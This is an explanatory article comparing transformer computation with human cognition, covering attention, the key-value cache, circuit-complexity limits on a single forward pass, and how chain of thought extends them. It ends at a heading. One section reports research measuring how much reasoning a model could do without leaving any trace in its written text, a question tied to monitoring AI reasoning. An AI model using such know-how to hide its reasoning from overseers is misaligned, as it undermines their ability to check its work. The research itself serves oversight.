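# How transformers differ from human cognition, and whether the differences matter

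## What does a transformer do with text, and how does a brain differ?

A transformer is an artificial neural network that processes sequences such as text. Google researchers introduced the design in *Attention Is All You Need*, a 2017 paper on machine translation, and it now underlies most large language models, including those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Earlier language networks were mostly recurrent, meaning they read one word at a time and updated an internal memory at each step. According to the entry on transformers in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, these networks had difficulty keeping context over long texts. A transformer has no such memory and instead relates the words of a text to one another directly, however far apart they are.

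The human brain is structured differently from a transformer. Its regions send signals back as well as forward, it holds only a few items in mind at a time, and its connections change with experience. Yet transformers hold conversations, translate and answer questions, and some psychologists use them as models of how people process language. The details of both systems determine whether these differences limit what a transformer can do or make its reasoning unlike a person's.

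### From words to vectors

Suppose a model has to continue the text "The cat sat". Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In this case there are three. The model stores a vector (a list of numbers) for every token in its vocabulary, and it looks up the vectors for these three. It also needs information about their order. Some designs add this to the vectors at this point, and others bring it in later, when the model compares tokens.

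From here on the model keeps one vector for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Small models use vectors of a few hundred numbers and large ones go into the tens of thousands. Each layer has an attention step and a feedforward step. If we leave out some rescaling, a layer changes the vector $x$ at one position like this:

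$$x' = x + \text{Attention}(x, \text{earlier positions}), \qquad x_{\text{new}} = x' + \text{Feedforward}(x')$$

Because both steps add, whatever one layer writes stays available to all the later ones unless some layer cancels it.

### Attention, with numbers

Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens. The model multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) gives the intuition: the query stands for the information a token needs, the key for what a token offers, and the value for the content it contributes. The model compares queries with keys and uses the results to mix the values:

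$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ contain the queries, keys and values of all positions, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key. The softmax function turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1 by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total.

In this invented example, the query at the position of "sat" is (2, 1, 0, 1). Each key has four numbers, so $\sqrt{d_k}$ is 2.

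| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | $e$ to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (0, 0, 3, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (1, 0) |
| cat | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (0, 4) |
| sat | (1, 0, 2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (2, 2) |

The output is 0.090 × (1, 0) + 0.665 × (0, 4) + 0.245 × (2, 2), or about (0.58, 3.15). Most of it comes from "cat". One more matrix converts this result to the length of the residual stream, and the model adds it to the stream at "sat", so that position now carries information about what did the sitting. A real layer runs many of these comparisons in parallel. Each is called a head and has its own matrices, often with 64 or 128 numbers per key. In models that generate text, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so "The" receives nothing from "cat".

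Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, which lacks this step and can only predict the next token from the present one. It can at best learn which words tend to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Given "sat", it would make the same prediction whether the subject was a cat or a parliament.

Despite its name, "attention" in a transformer doesn't match attention in psychology very well. The Transmitter's essay *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* points out that the operation assigns a strength to the relation between pairs of words. Neuroscientists usually use the term for a selective change in processing that depends on expectation or deliberate control.

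### The rest of the pass, and the loop

The feedforward step follows attention and works on each position separately. It multiplies each position's vector by a large matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. Then the next layer begins. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 96 layers. All positions go through a layer in parallel, but the layers run one after another.

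After the last layer, the model takes the vector at the last position, here "sat", and multiplies it by a matrix to get one score for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities, as *VISIT* (2023) describes for GPT-2. Suppose "on" gets 0.5, "down" gets 0.125 and thousands of other tokens share the rest. That completes one forward pass. Software then picks a token, often at random according to these probabilities, and adds it to the text. If it picks "down", the input to the next pass is "The cat sat down". This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end.

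Psycholinguists often use these probabilities to calculate a word's surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of the probability a predictor gave the word before it appeared. If a model gave "down" a probability of 0.125 and it turns out to be the next word, its surprisal is −log₂(0.125) = 3 bits. The less expected a word is, the higher its surprisal. A model's forward pass takes about as long for an easy word as for a hard one, so its running time is a poor measure of difficulty, and researchers compare surprisal with human reading times instead.

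### The key-value cache and the fixed weights

A transformer that has processed "The cat sat" doesn't need to process those words again to continue "The cat sat down". Only the newest token needs a query, but attention compares that query with the keys of every token so far and combines their values. Implementations therefore save each layer's keys and values in a key-value cache. They fill the cache by processing the prompt in parallel. Each later pass processes one new token, adds its key and value to the cache in every layer, and reads the keys and values already stored there.

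The cache gets large. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) puts its size at 69,120 bytes per token for DeepSeek-V2, a model with an unusually compact cache, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes up about 6.9 gigabytes.

Is the cache a memory in the sense that a brain has one? It stores intermediate results from every layer, so later tokens can use work that the model did on earlier ones, including work that never appeared in the text. The essay in The Transmitter therefore goes too far in saying that transformers operate without any memory of their states at the previous step and "externalize" working memory by lengthening the input. But a layer can use what the layers below it produced at earlier positions, never what the layers above it produced. Only the chosen token passes from the top of the stack back to the bottom. The cache is also fully determined by the tokens and the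 weights. If an operator deletes it and runs the same text through the model again, the same cache comes back (up to rounding), so the deletion adds computing time but loses no information.

When a conversation ends, nothing from it remains in the model. Some products store information outside the model. *Noosemia* (2025), a paper on why people attribute intentions to AI systems, mentions ChatGPT's memory features. Such features typically save text and, in a later conversation, put it back into the context window, which is the text the model can consult.

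The weights, meaning the numbers in all the matrices above, stay the same throughout. Software sets them during training by comparing the model's predictions with the tokens that actually came next in a huge body of text, working out how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusting each one slightly. In ordinary use, the software runs only the forward pass and doesn't adjust the weights, for practical reasons. One set of weights serves many users at once, so an adjustment for one conversation would affect everyone else's. An adjustment would also make the cache stale, because the old weights produced the keys and values in it.

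### What the brain does differently

Connections in the brain run in both directions. Areas that respond to simple features of an image or sound send signals to areas that respond to whole objects or words, which send signals back, so activity can circulate for some time after a stimulus has gone. According to The Transmitter's essay, the brain encodes time and recent input in this circulating activity and in brief changes in the strength of connections. A transformer has nothing like a running clock. The essay points out that ChatGPT cannot follow a request to wait 10 seconds before naming the capital of Canada unless it calls an outside program.

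People also hold very little in mind at once, in what psychologists call working memory. *United Minds or Isolated Agents?* (2025) describes it as a limited-capacity system, associated with the prefrontal cortex, that filters information by selective attention. A reader halfway down a page remembers the gist and perhaps the last few words, while a language model can use every token on the page. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) argues that this perfect access to earlier words makes language models worse models of human readers. But a language model may not use all those tokens well. *Unable to Forget* (2025) reports that language models suffer from proactive interference, in which earlier material disrupts the retrieval of later material. Psychologists first described this problem in people.

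Synapses, the junctions between neurons, change in strength as a person perceives and acts, and most neuroscientists regard these changes as the basis of long-term memory. Rumelhart's *The Architecture of Mind* gives the simplest version of a learning rule that the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949, in which the connection between two units strengthens when both are highly active. In symbols, $\Delta w_{ij} = \varepsilon\, a_i\, o_j$, where $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from unit $j$ to unit $i$, $a_i$ is the activity of the receiving unit, $o_j$ is the output of the sending unit and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. The rule applies whenever the units are active, so it needs no separate training period.

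### The 100-step argument

In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard argued that because neurons are slow, the brain must do a great deal of work in parallel at each step. A person can recognise a word or a face in about half a second. If a neuron needs about 5 milliseconds to respond to its inputs and pass on a signal, the brain has time for a chain of only about 100 dependent steps, whereas a conventional computer program for the same task may run through millions of instructions. Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, used this "100-step rule" to exclude any conventional computer model of simple mental tasks.

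The number is rough. At 20 milliseconds per neuron, the same half second allows only 25 steps. Volgushev (2016), in *Cortical Specializations Underlying Fast Computations*, also treats the relevant interval as the time a group of neurons takes to process a change in its input and communicate the result to the next group. The argument covers only quick judgements, because someone who thinks about a chess move for ten minutes has time for a far longer chain of steps.

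The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn defended the view that the mind manipulates structured symbols, somewhat as a program does, against researchers who modelled it with networks of simple units. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), they replied that the argument rules out only the absurd idea that a brain carries out its procedures the way an electronic computer does. Symbolic procedures can also run in parallel, and the absolute speed of a process depends on the hardware. Mallon adds, in a set of lecture notes, that the count depends on what one calls a step. Pressing "print", for example, is one step for the user and thousands for the computer.

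That last objection matters for any comparison with transformers. GPT-3's 96 layers, with two steps each, come to 192 steps per token. This is close to Feldman's figure, but the two counts don't measure the same thing, because a step of attention over thousands of tokens is a very different operation from the response of a group of neurons. The form of the argument still applies to transformers. Both systems do an enormous amount in parallel but have a limited chain of dependent steps for a quick response, so we can ask of either one which problems fit into such a chain.

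### Four differences, with qualifications

Short comparisons of transformers and brains tend to repeat the four statements below. Each contains something true.

| Usual statement about transformers | The brain, by contrast | Where the statement is too simple |
|---|---|---|
| They do a fixed amount of computation per token. | Activity can circulate for longer when a case is hard. | The number of layers is fixed, but a longer context adds computation, because each new token has to be compared with more keys. A model can also write more tokens before it answers, and each one brings another forward pass. |
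| They have access to the whole context. | Working memory holds a few items. | Access ends at the edge of the context window and, in models that generate text, runs only backwards. Interference can keep a model from using what is there. |
| They keep no state between calls. | Activity and connections carry over from one moment to the next. | The cache persists within one conversation, or the software rebuilds it from the text. Some products save notes for later conversations. |
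| They learn only in training. | Synapses change all the time. | The weights are fixed in use, but examples or instructions in the context window can change a model's behaviour (in-context learning). Developers can also train a released model further. |

With a cache, the work per new token grows in proportion to the length of the context (*Beyond Speedup*, 2026), so a token at position 10,000 takes more arithmetic than one at position 10. The extra arithmetic runs in parallel within the same layers, so the token still passes through the same number of layers. People who call the computation fixed usually mean this serial depth, and they are right that it is constant.

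### Three ways to be humanlike

Even if all four differences are real, whether a transformer reasons like a person depends on the level of description at which we compare them. The standard tool for separating these levels comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, whose book *Vision* (1982) distinguished what a system computes, the procedure it uses, and the hardware that carries the procedure out. A cash register and a shopkeeper both compute sums, but the shopkeeper may add column by column and carry the tens, while the register works in binary. Their hardware also differs, since the register runs on circuits and the shopkeeper on neurons.

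Marr's levels help to separate three claims people make when they call a model humanlike. The first is that it gives the same answers as people, which concerns only what the system computes. The second is that it makes errors and slows down on the same problems as people. The third, and strongest, is that it uses the same procedure as people.

Two systems can give the same answer without working the same way. A pocket calculator and a careful person both get 408 for 17 × 24, but the person takes longer over it than over 2 × 3 and sometimes forgets a carry, and the calculator does neither. If someone programmed the calculator to pause on large numbers and occasionally drop a carry, it would match people's delays and errors too, but it still wouldn't multiply the way they do. Language models are a less artificial example. Both they and people usually choose the right verb, but English speakers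 sometimes write "the key to the cabinets are" because they match the verb to the nearby plural. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* reports that transformers make this kind of error much less often than people.

Philosophers of cognitive science call two systems weakly equivalent if they produce the same outputs from the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also do so by the same procedure. *Connectionism Reconsidered* considers it highly doubtful that many networks trained by backpropagation, the error-correction method also used to train transformers, are strongly equivalent to people. But it argues that weakly equivalent models can still teach us something about general principles.

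Errors and delays fall between the two and serve mainly as evidence. Fodor and Pylyshyn dismissed absolute speed but accepted that differences in response time between inputs can reveal which processes are involved. If people slow down on exactly the problems where a proposed procedure needs more steps, that is evidence for the procedure, though not proof, as the doctored calculator shows. For transformers, researchers must first choose a substitute for delay, such as surprisal or the number of tokens a model writes before it answers.

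Rumelhart disagrees with Fodor and Pylyshyn about whether one can argue from the structure directly, without this evidence. For Fodor and Pylyshyn, slow neurons are a fact about hardware, and the same procedure could run on very different machinery. Rumelhart calls the comparison with ordinary computers misleading. Programs run alike on an IBM and an Apple because the two machines have the same general design, but when the general design differs, it determines which procedures are easy to carry out. On his view, the four differences in the table give some reason to expect a transformer to use different procedures from a brain. They don't establish that it does, because training may still produce a procedure that the design makes difficult.

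## How much reasoning fits into one fixed pass?

One forward pass can solve only problems whose chain of dependent steps fits within the model's fixed number of layers. Theorists study which problems these are by comparing transformers with circuits, an older model of parallel computation.

### Circuits and depth

A circuit takes bits as input and passes them through gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate flips a single bit. Wires only run forward. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. If all the gates on a level work at once, depth corresponds to time and size to the amount of hardware.

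Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so theorists study families of circuits, one for each input length n, and ask how size and depth grow with n. In the classes below, size can grow no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

| Class | Gates | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | AND, OR and NOT; AND and OR take any number of inputs | Constant |
| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1 | Constant |
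| NC1 | AND, OR and NOT, with at most two inputs each | Grows in proportion to log n |

Majority gates add the ability to count. Suppose a light is off and n people in turn either flip the switch or leave it alone. The light ends up on if the number of flips is odd, and no AC0 family can compute this for every n. A majority gate with some extra inputs fixed at 0 or 1 can test whether at least k people flipped the switch. One level of these gates runs the test for every k. The next levels pick out the exact count, and an OR gate checks whether it is odd, so the depth does not grow with n.

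TC0 lies inside NC1, because circuits of two-input gates can compute the majority of n bits in depth proportional to log n. Nobody knows whether NC1 contains anything outside TC0.

### Five cups and n swaps

Five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and someone swaps two of them at a time. An observer can find the order after n swaps by updating it after each one, which takes n dependent steps. But two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement of the five positions, and two rearrangements also combine into one, so an observer can also combine the swaps in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on.

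We can write a rearrangement as five digits. The first digit is the old position of the cup now in position 1, the second is the same for position 2, and so on. Swapping positions 1 and 2 is then 21345. In the table, we work through eight swaps.

| Swaps, by position | After level 1 | After level 2 | After level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, then 2 and 3 | 23145 | 43152 (first four swaps) | 14235 (all eight) |
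| 4 and 5, then 1 and 5 | 42351 | | |
| 2 and 4, then 1 and 3 | 34125 | 31524 (last four swaps) | |
| 3 and 5, then 2 and 5 | 13542 | | |

Combining 23145 with 42351 means using each digit of the second number as a position in the first. The fourth digit of 23145 is 4, the second is 3, the third is 1, the fifth is 5 and the first is 2, which gives 43152. The final result, 14235, puts the cups in the order A, D, B, C, E, and following the swaps one at a time gives the same order.

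This takes seven combinations, but only three have to happen one after another. Each level halves the number of items left, so n swaps need about log₂ n levels, which is 3 for 8 swaps and 10 for 1,024. Five cups can be arranged in only 120 ways, so a small circuit of fixed depth can carry out each combination, and the whole problem is in NC1.

A constant-depth method can track two cups, because only the number of swaps matters, as with the light switch. With five cups, the order of the swaps matters too, and no one has found a way to reduce the problem to counting. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that tracking five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1, so a constant-depth method for five cups would make TC0 and NC1 the same class.

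### Where transformers fall

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what theorists have proved. The central result for a single pass is that a transformer without a chain of thought can only solve problems in TC0. The proof builds a circuit that imitates the model. Each operation in a layer becomes a small block of gates with constant depth. Attention averages over up to n values, and the circuit uses majority gates to compute these averages. The number of layers doesn't depend on n, so the whole circuit has constant depth too.

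The result depends on how precisely the model stores numbers. Theorists usually allow a number of bits proportional to log n. A position that attends evenly to 1,024 tokens gives each a weight of 1/1,024, which takes about 10 bits to store. If the number of bits stays fixed while the text grows, such a weight eventually rounds to zero, and the model is limited to AC0. Unlimited precision could take the model beyond TC0, but no computer has it. Real models use a fixed number of bits, often 16 or 32, but the logarithmic assumption still suits them reasonably well, since log₂ n is only about 18 for a context window of 256,000 tokens.

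The bound also depends on the type of attention. TC0 is the bound for the softmax attention of real models and for an idealised version that splits its weight evenly among the highest-scoring positions. If each position reads only the single highest-scoring position, the model falls within AC0 at any precision.

TC0 includes nontrivial problems, such as sorting a list and multiplying two long numbers. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, transformers can solve every problem in TC0 if the length of their vectors can grow as some power of n.

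### Proved limits and conditional ones

A transformer provably stays within TC0. To conclude that it can't track five cups through arbitrarily many swaps, we must also assume that TC0 and NC1 are different. Other limits depend on different assumptions, and some don't depend on any.

| Limit on one pass, over all input lengths | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| With a fixed number of bits per number, a transformer can't compute the majority of n bits. | Nothing further |
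| With about log n bits per number, it can't solve anything outside TC0. | Nothing further |
| With about log n bits per number, it can't track five cups. | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Even if its depth grows with log n, it can't evaluate an arbitrary circuit that it gets as input. | NC ≠ P, meaning that some problems a computer can solve in polynomial time don't fit into any circuit whose depth is a power of log n |

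*TC0 wires*, an entry in an online catalogue of open problems, lists the question of whether TC0 equals NC1 as open after a check on 10 August 2026. AI systems have settled many old questions since then, but apparently not this one. *OpenAI Math* (2026), a selection of OpenAI's AI-generated results on the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's website, covers 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science as of 7 October. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous statement about how hard it is to find approximate solutions, but nothing that separates or equates TC0 and NC1.

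In November, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that concerns circuits that add and multiply. According to Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes. P versus NP was also still open on 3 December, according to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Resolving it would not by itself decide whether TC0 equals NC1.

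Most theorists expect the two classes to differ, but the proved bounds are far too weak to show it. A 1997 result (see *TC0 wires*) shows that a threshold circuit (one with gates of the majority type) of depth d needs about $n^{1+c^{-d}}$ wires to solve the light-switch problem, with c ≈ 2.41. Ignoring constant factors, 1,000 inputs require roughly 1,600 wires at depth 3 and hardly more than one wire per input at depth 10. A separation requires a bound that exceeds every fixed power of n, though a bound of the same form as the 1997 one would be enough to establish it if it held for every c above 1 and for a problem as hard as any in NC1, such as the cups. The usual style of proof also faces a known obstacle, because such a proof would break certain pseudorandom functions that TC0 circuits can compute and that cryptographers believe to be secure.

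Other results relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which has since been refuted. The hypothesis is that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$ for some fixed c > 0. 3-SAT is the problem of choosing true or false for n variables to satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each. OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation in October 2026, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another, which an internal Claude model discovered. The strong form of the hypothesis is therefore false too. Results that assumed either form have lost their support, but as Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), that does not make them false.

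For transformers, this mainly affects claims about running time. The strong form implies that no algorithm can find a perpendicular pair among n vectors much faster than by checking all the pairs, and researchers had used that result to argue that attention can't avoid comparing every query with every key. The TC0 bound doesn't depend on either hypothesis.

### Adding depth and adding width

Combining n swaps in pairs takes log₂ n levels, and Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a transformer whose depth grows at that rate can do it. Their theorem covers every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve by reading the input once, including the cup problem, whose states are the 120 arrangements. For inputs of length n, $4\lceil\log_2 n\rceil + 5$ layers are enough, where the brackets mean rounding up. This is 17 layers for 8 swaps and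 45 for 1,024. A second version gets its depth by repeating one block of layers, as a looped transformer does.

They prove a similar result for deciding whether a network of points and arrows contains a path from one point, s, to another, t, a problem much like following a chain of inferences. There is a path of at most 16 arrows from s to t if some midpoint can be reached from s in at most 8 arrows and t can be reached from that midpoint in at most 8. Each level of the computation doubles the distance covered, and $2\lceil\log_2 n\rceil + 18$ layers are enough for n points.

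Extra width doesn't replace this depth. A wider model has longer vectors or more token positions, so it can do more at each level, but the chain of levels stays the same length. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a fixed-depth transformer remains in TC0 as long as its width grows no faster than some power of n. In theory, a model could skip the intermediate levels by storing the answer for every possible sequence of swaps. There are 10 ways to choose two cups out of five, so the table would need 100 million entries for 8 swaps and $10^{1024}$ for 1,024, which is faster growth than any power of n. The theorem doesn't rule out every method that needs less width than the table, and if TC0 turned out to equal NC1, the theorem would no longer show that tracking the cups requires more depth.

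Training experiments agree with the theory. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on 100 million sequences of rearrangements of five objects, up to 1,024 long, and measured how far into a sequence each model kept at least 95% accuracy. They used only rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce, which are just as hard to track. One set of models had vectors of length 512 and between 6 and 24 layers. The other had 6 layers and vectors of length 128 to 1,024. For depth d, width w and reliable length n, the best runs fit these lines:

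$$d = 4.8\log_2 n - 15.8, \qquad n = 7.2\log_2 w - 41.7$$

The first formula implies that about five more layers double the length a model can handle, and that 24 layers reach roughly 310 rearrangements. The second implies that doubling the width adds about seven rearrangements, so a 6-layer model would need vectors with several hundred trillion entries to match the 24-layer one. That figure is a long extrapolation from only four widths, and all these models trained only on this task. Still, the measured 4.8 layers per doubling is close to the 4 in the theoretical construction, so training produced a method about as efficient as the designed one.

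### One input of fixed length

The theorems about TC0 concern inputs that grow without limit. If the classes differ, a transformer with a given number of layers fails to track the cups beyond some number of swaps, but that number could be 50 or 50 million. For any single length, some constant-depth circuit works, even if it is only a huge table of answers.

By Merrill and Sabharwal's formula, a 32-layer model has enough layers to use the pairwise method on up to 64 swaps, and an 80-layer model on up to 262,144. (Their own figures are 107 and 440,000, which leave out the rounding up.) So an 80-layer model could in principle follow one swap per token through a context window of 256,000 tokens without reaching the theoretical limit.

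Someone could in principle build these models by choosing the weights for this task, but training on ordinary text might never produce such weights. The construction can also need a very long input. For the path problem, 32 layers can handle up to 128 points, but the proof adds n³ blank tokens to the input to hold intermediate results, where n is the number of points. At 128 points that is about 2.1 million tokens, more than most models accept.

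### Counting steps in Gemma 3

Counting layers gives only a crude measure of the longest chain in a real model, since each layer contains many operations. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind count smaller steps to study how much reasoning a model could do without leaving any trace in its text. One step is adding or multiplying two numbers, taking the larger or smaller of two numbers, or applying a simple function to one number. Steps that can run in parallel count as one, so summing n numbers by repeatedly adding pairs takes about log₂ n steps.

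They apply this to Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. At the longest input each model accepts, they find that one forward pass has a serial depth of at most 4,490 for the 1B model (with about a billion weights) and 11,662 for the 27B model. The bound for the 27B model is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so lengthening the input from 1,024 tokens to 131,072 adds only 140 steps, about 1%. In TC0 the depth doesn't grow at all, because a majority gate accepts any number of inputs at once.

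These numbers are upper bounds, since a cleverer circuit might compute the same function with less depth. They also depend on how someone writes the circuit down. An automatic calculator by the same researchers gives 14,856 for the 27B model because it misses some ways of merging steps. The model's 11,662 steps are also not steps of reasoning in the ordinary sense, because it takes 13 of them to compute a sum of 4,096 products, which is the kind of sum a matrix multiplication requires for each entry of its result.

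### Extra positions without extra layers

Adding tokens to a prompt increases the amount of computation in a pass but not its depth. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (December 2025) tested whether this helps models that must answer mathematics problems at once, with no written reasoning. Each prompt stated the problem once, repeated it several times, or followed it with filler, usually the numbers from 1 to 100 or 300. There were two sets of problems, one of 907 mostly easy competition problems and one of computer-generated arithmetic with five to seven operations. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

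| Model | Competition: once | Repeated 5 times | Filler to 300 | Arithmetic: once | Repeated 10 times | Filler to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2 | 51.2 | 51.0 | 46.8 | 59.8 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.1–47.1 | 53.7 | 53.3 | 53.2 | 68.3 | 31.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0 | 31.0 | 29.1 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4o | 19.2 | 19.1 | 18.4 | 15.0 | 14.3 | 14.2 |

Filler tokens can help even though they contain no information about the problem, because the model can attend to the problem at each filler position and work on some part of it. In an expression such as (17 × 4) − (36 + 58), one position might compute the product while another computes the sum. The final position can then collect both results and subtract, but only in a later layer than the ones that produced them. The filler is also fixed in advance, so no result from the top layer returns to the bottom as input.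 Filler therefore lets the model do more work in parallel, but the longest chain of dependent steps still has to fit into the same number of layers.

Merrill and Sabharwal count added blank tokens as a kind of width, and their theorem shows that the model stays in TC0 even if the number of these tokens grows as a power of the input length n. The extra positions can still help with problems that look very serial to a person, if the model has enough layers but too little room to hold the intermediate results.

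At least for Claude Opus 4.5, the improvement comes from the filler tokens themselves, not from the longer prompt making the model try harder or suggesting that a correct answer matters. Greenblatt tested this on the competition problems. When the prompt mentioned filler but none followed, the model scored 45.8%, almost the same as with no filler. When the prompt included filler but described it as "distractor tokens", the model still scored 51.1%. Rows of dots and meaningless Latin text worked about as well as numbers.

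Neither method helped GPT-4o, and Gemini 3 Pro did much worse at arithmetic with filler. For Claude Opus 4.5, counting to 1,000 helped less with arithmetic than counting to 100. Greenblatt also leaves open whether the extra tokens help with anything except arithmetic, which plays some part in most of the competition problems. The gain of six percentage points is also small compared with the gain from written reasoning. The same model solved 90.6% of the competition problems when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning.

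Repeating the question may help in a way that filler can't. A token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the model processes the start of a problem before it has seen what the problem asks. Even the first words of a second copy can draw on the whole question. This might explain why repeats helped GPT-5.2 more than filler did, though the two had nearly equal effects on Claude Opus 4.5.

### Chaining stored facts

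Some short questions also need steps in a fixed order. To name the chemical element whose atomic number is the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died, a model first has to retrieve the age, 76, and then the element, osmium. Its training text is unlikely to have linked Euler with osmium, so it can't easily skip the first step. The circuit theorems don't address a difficulty that arises because each layer has its own weights. Suppose the weights that connect 76 with osmium are in layer 20, but the model doesn't retrieve 76 until layer 30. It then can't combine the two facts in that pass, even though its weights store both and it has more than enough layers for two steps.

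In a follow-up on 1 January 2026, however, Greenblatt reported that recent models can chain two and even three stored facts without writing anything down, at least some of the time. Repeating the question also helps here, and for some models the benefit keeps growing up to 20 repeats.

The benefit is harder to explain than for arithmetic, because the Euler question has no obvious part to work on in parallel. Some readers of the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guess that repetition makes the question more prominent to the model, or that the model computes an answer unreliably at several positions and outputs the most common one. Another reader suggests that stored results from earlier tokens allow rudimentary serial thinking. The key-value cache passes these results only from lower layers to higher ones, so it can't lengthen the chain, but repeats could still help the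 model use its layers better. In the second copy, the word "Euler" comes after a full copy of the question, so the model can already use the information that the question is about his age. It might then retrieve 76 in an earlier layer, leaving more layers for finding the element.

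## How far does writing out steps lift the limit?

A token that the model writes depends on what the model has computed, unlike filler or a repeated question. The token enters the first layer at the next position, so all the layers can work on the result again. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of the result to zero.

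A model that writes n tokens before its answer makes n + 1 passes in a row, so its longest possible chain of steps is about n + 1 times as long as in a single pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' upper bound for Gemma 3 27B was 11,662 small steps per pass. With 1,000 written tokens, the bound rises to about 11.7 million.

### The cups, one swap at a time

With a chain of thought (intermediate steps that the model writes and reads back), a model can follow the five cups without combining swaps in pairs. Starting from ABCDE, it writes the new arrangement after each of the same eight swaps as before.

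| Swap | 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 | 4 and 5 | 1 and 5 | 2 and 4 | 1 and 3 | 3 and 5 | 2 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes | BACDE | BCADE | BCAED | DCAEB | DEACB | AEDCB | AEBCD | ADBCE |

Suppose each of the 120 arrangements has its own token. To write the next arrangement, the model needs the current one, which is the token it has just written, and the next swap, which attention can fetch from the prompt. A feedforward step then looks up the result in a table of 1,200 cases (120 arrangements × 10 possible swaps). The same few layers are enough whether there are 8 swaps or 8,000.

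The hard part is fetching the right swap. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, give a method. At the k-th written token, one attention head averages over a start marker, which has the value 1, and the k − 1 earlier written tokens, which have the value 0. The average is 1/k, so the model now knows how far it has got. It turns this number into a vector of length 1:

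$$\varphi(k) = \frac{(k,\ 1,\ -k,\ -1)}{\sqrt{2k^2+2}}$$

The inner product of two such vectors is 1 if the two numbers are equal and less than 1 otherwise (for 3 and 4, it is 0.997). If each swap in the prompt has a key built from its own position, an attention head that reads only the highest-scoring position will find swap k.

### What a longer chain adds

The cup tracker is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads its input once. The theorems below show which problems become solvable as the number of written tokens grows with the input length n.

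| Written tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| About log n | Nothing outside TC0, the limit for a single pass |
| About n | Everything a finite automaton can solve, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Up to some power of n | Exactly the problems in P, which a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Everything a Turing machine can compute |

A logarithmic chain adds so little because a circuit can try every possible chain at once. If each token is 0 or 1, there are 1,024 possible chains of 10 tokens. The circuit runs the model on all of them in parallel and keeps the one in which every token matches what the model would have written. With log n tokens, the number of chains grows only as a power of n, and the depth stays constant. Li and colleagues use this argument to prove the TC0 bound for one standard way of storing numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal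 prove a weaker bound, which allows any problem that a computer can solve with about log n bits of memory, but they know of no concrete problem for which a logarithmic chain would help.

A linear chain does help, provided TC0 and NC1 are different, because it can track the cups.

Longer chains keep adding power. In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) prove that for any reasonable budget of r(n) ≥ n tokens and any ε > 0, a budget of r(n)^(1+ε) solves strictly more problems. For example, about n^1.01 tokens can solve some problems that about n tokens can't. The result doesn't depend on unproved conjectures about circuits. The proof starts from a classical theorem that computers solve more problems with more time, which already separates r from r⁹. If r and r^(1+ε) tokens were equally powerful, padding the inputs with blank symbols would show the same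 for r^(1+ε) and r^(1+2ε), and so on up to r⁹, contradicting that separation. The argument shows that such problems exist but doesn't produce a natural example.

### Writing down a Turing machine

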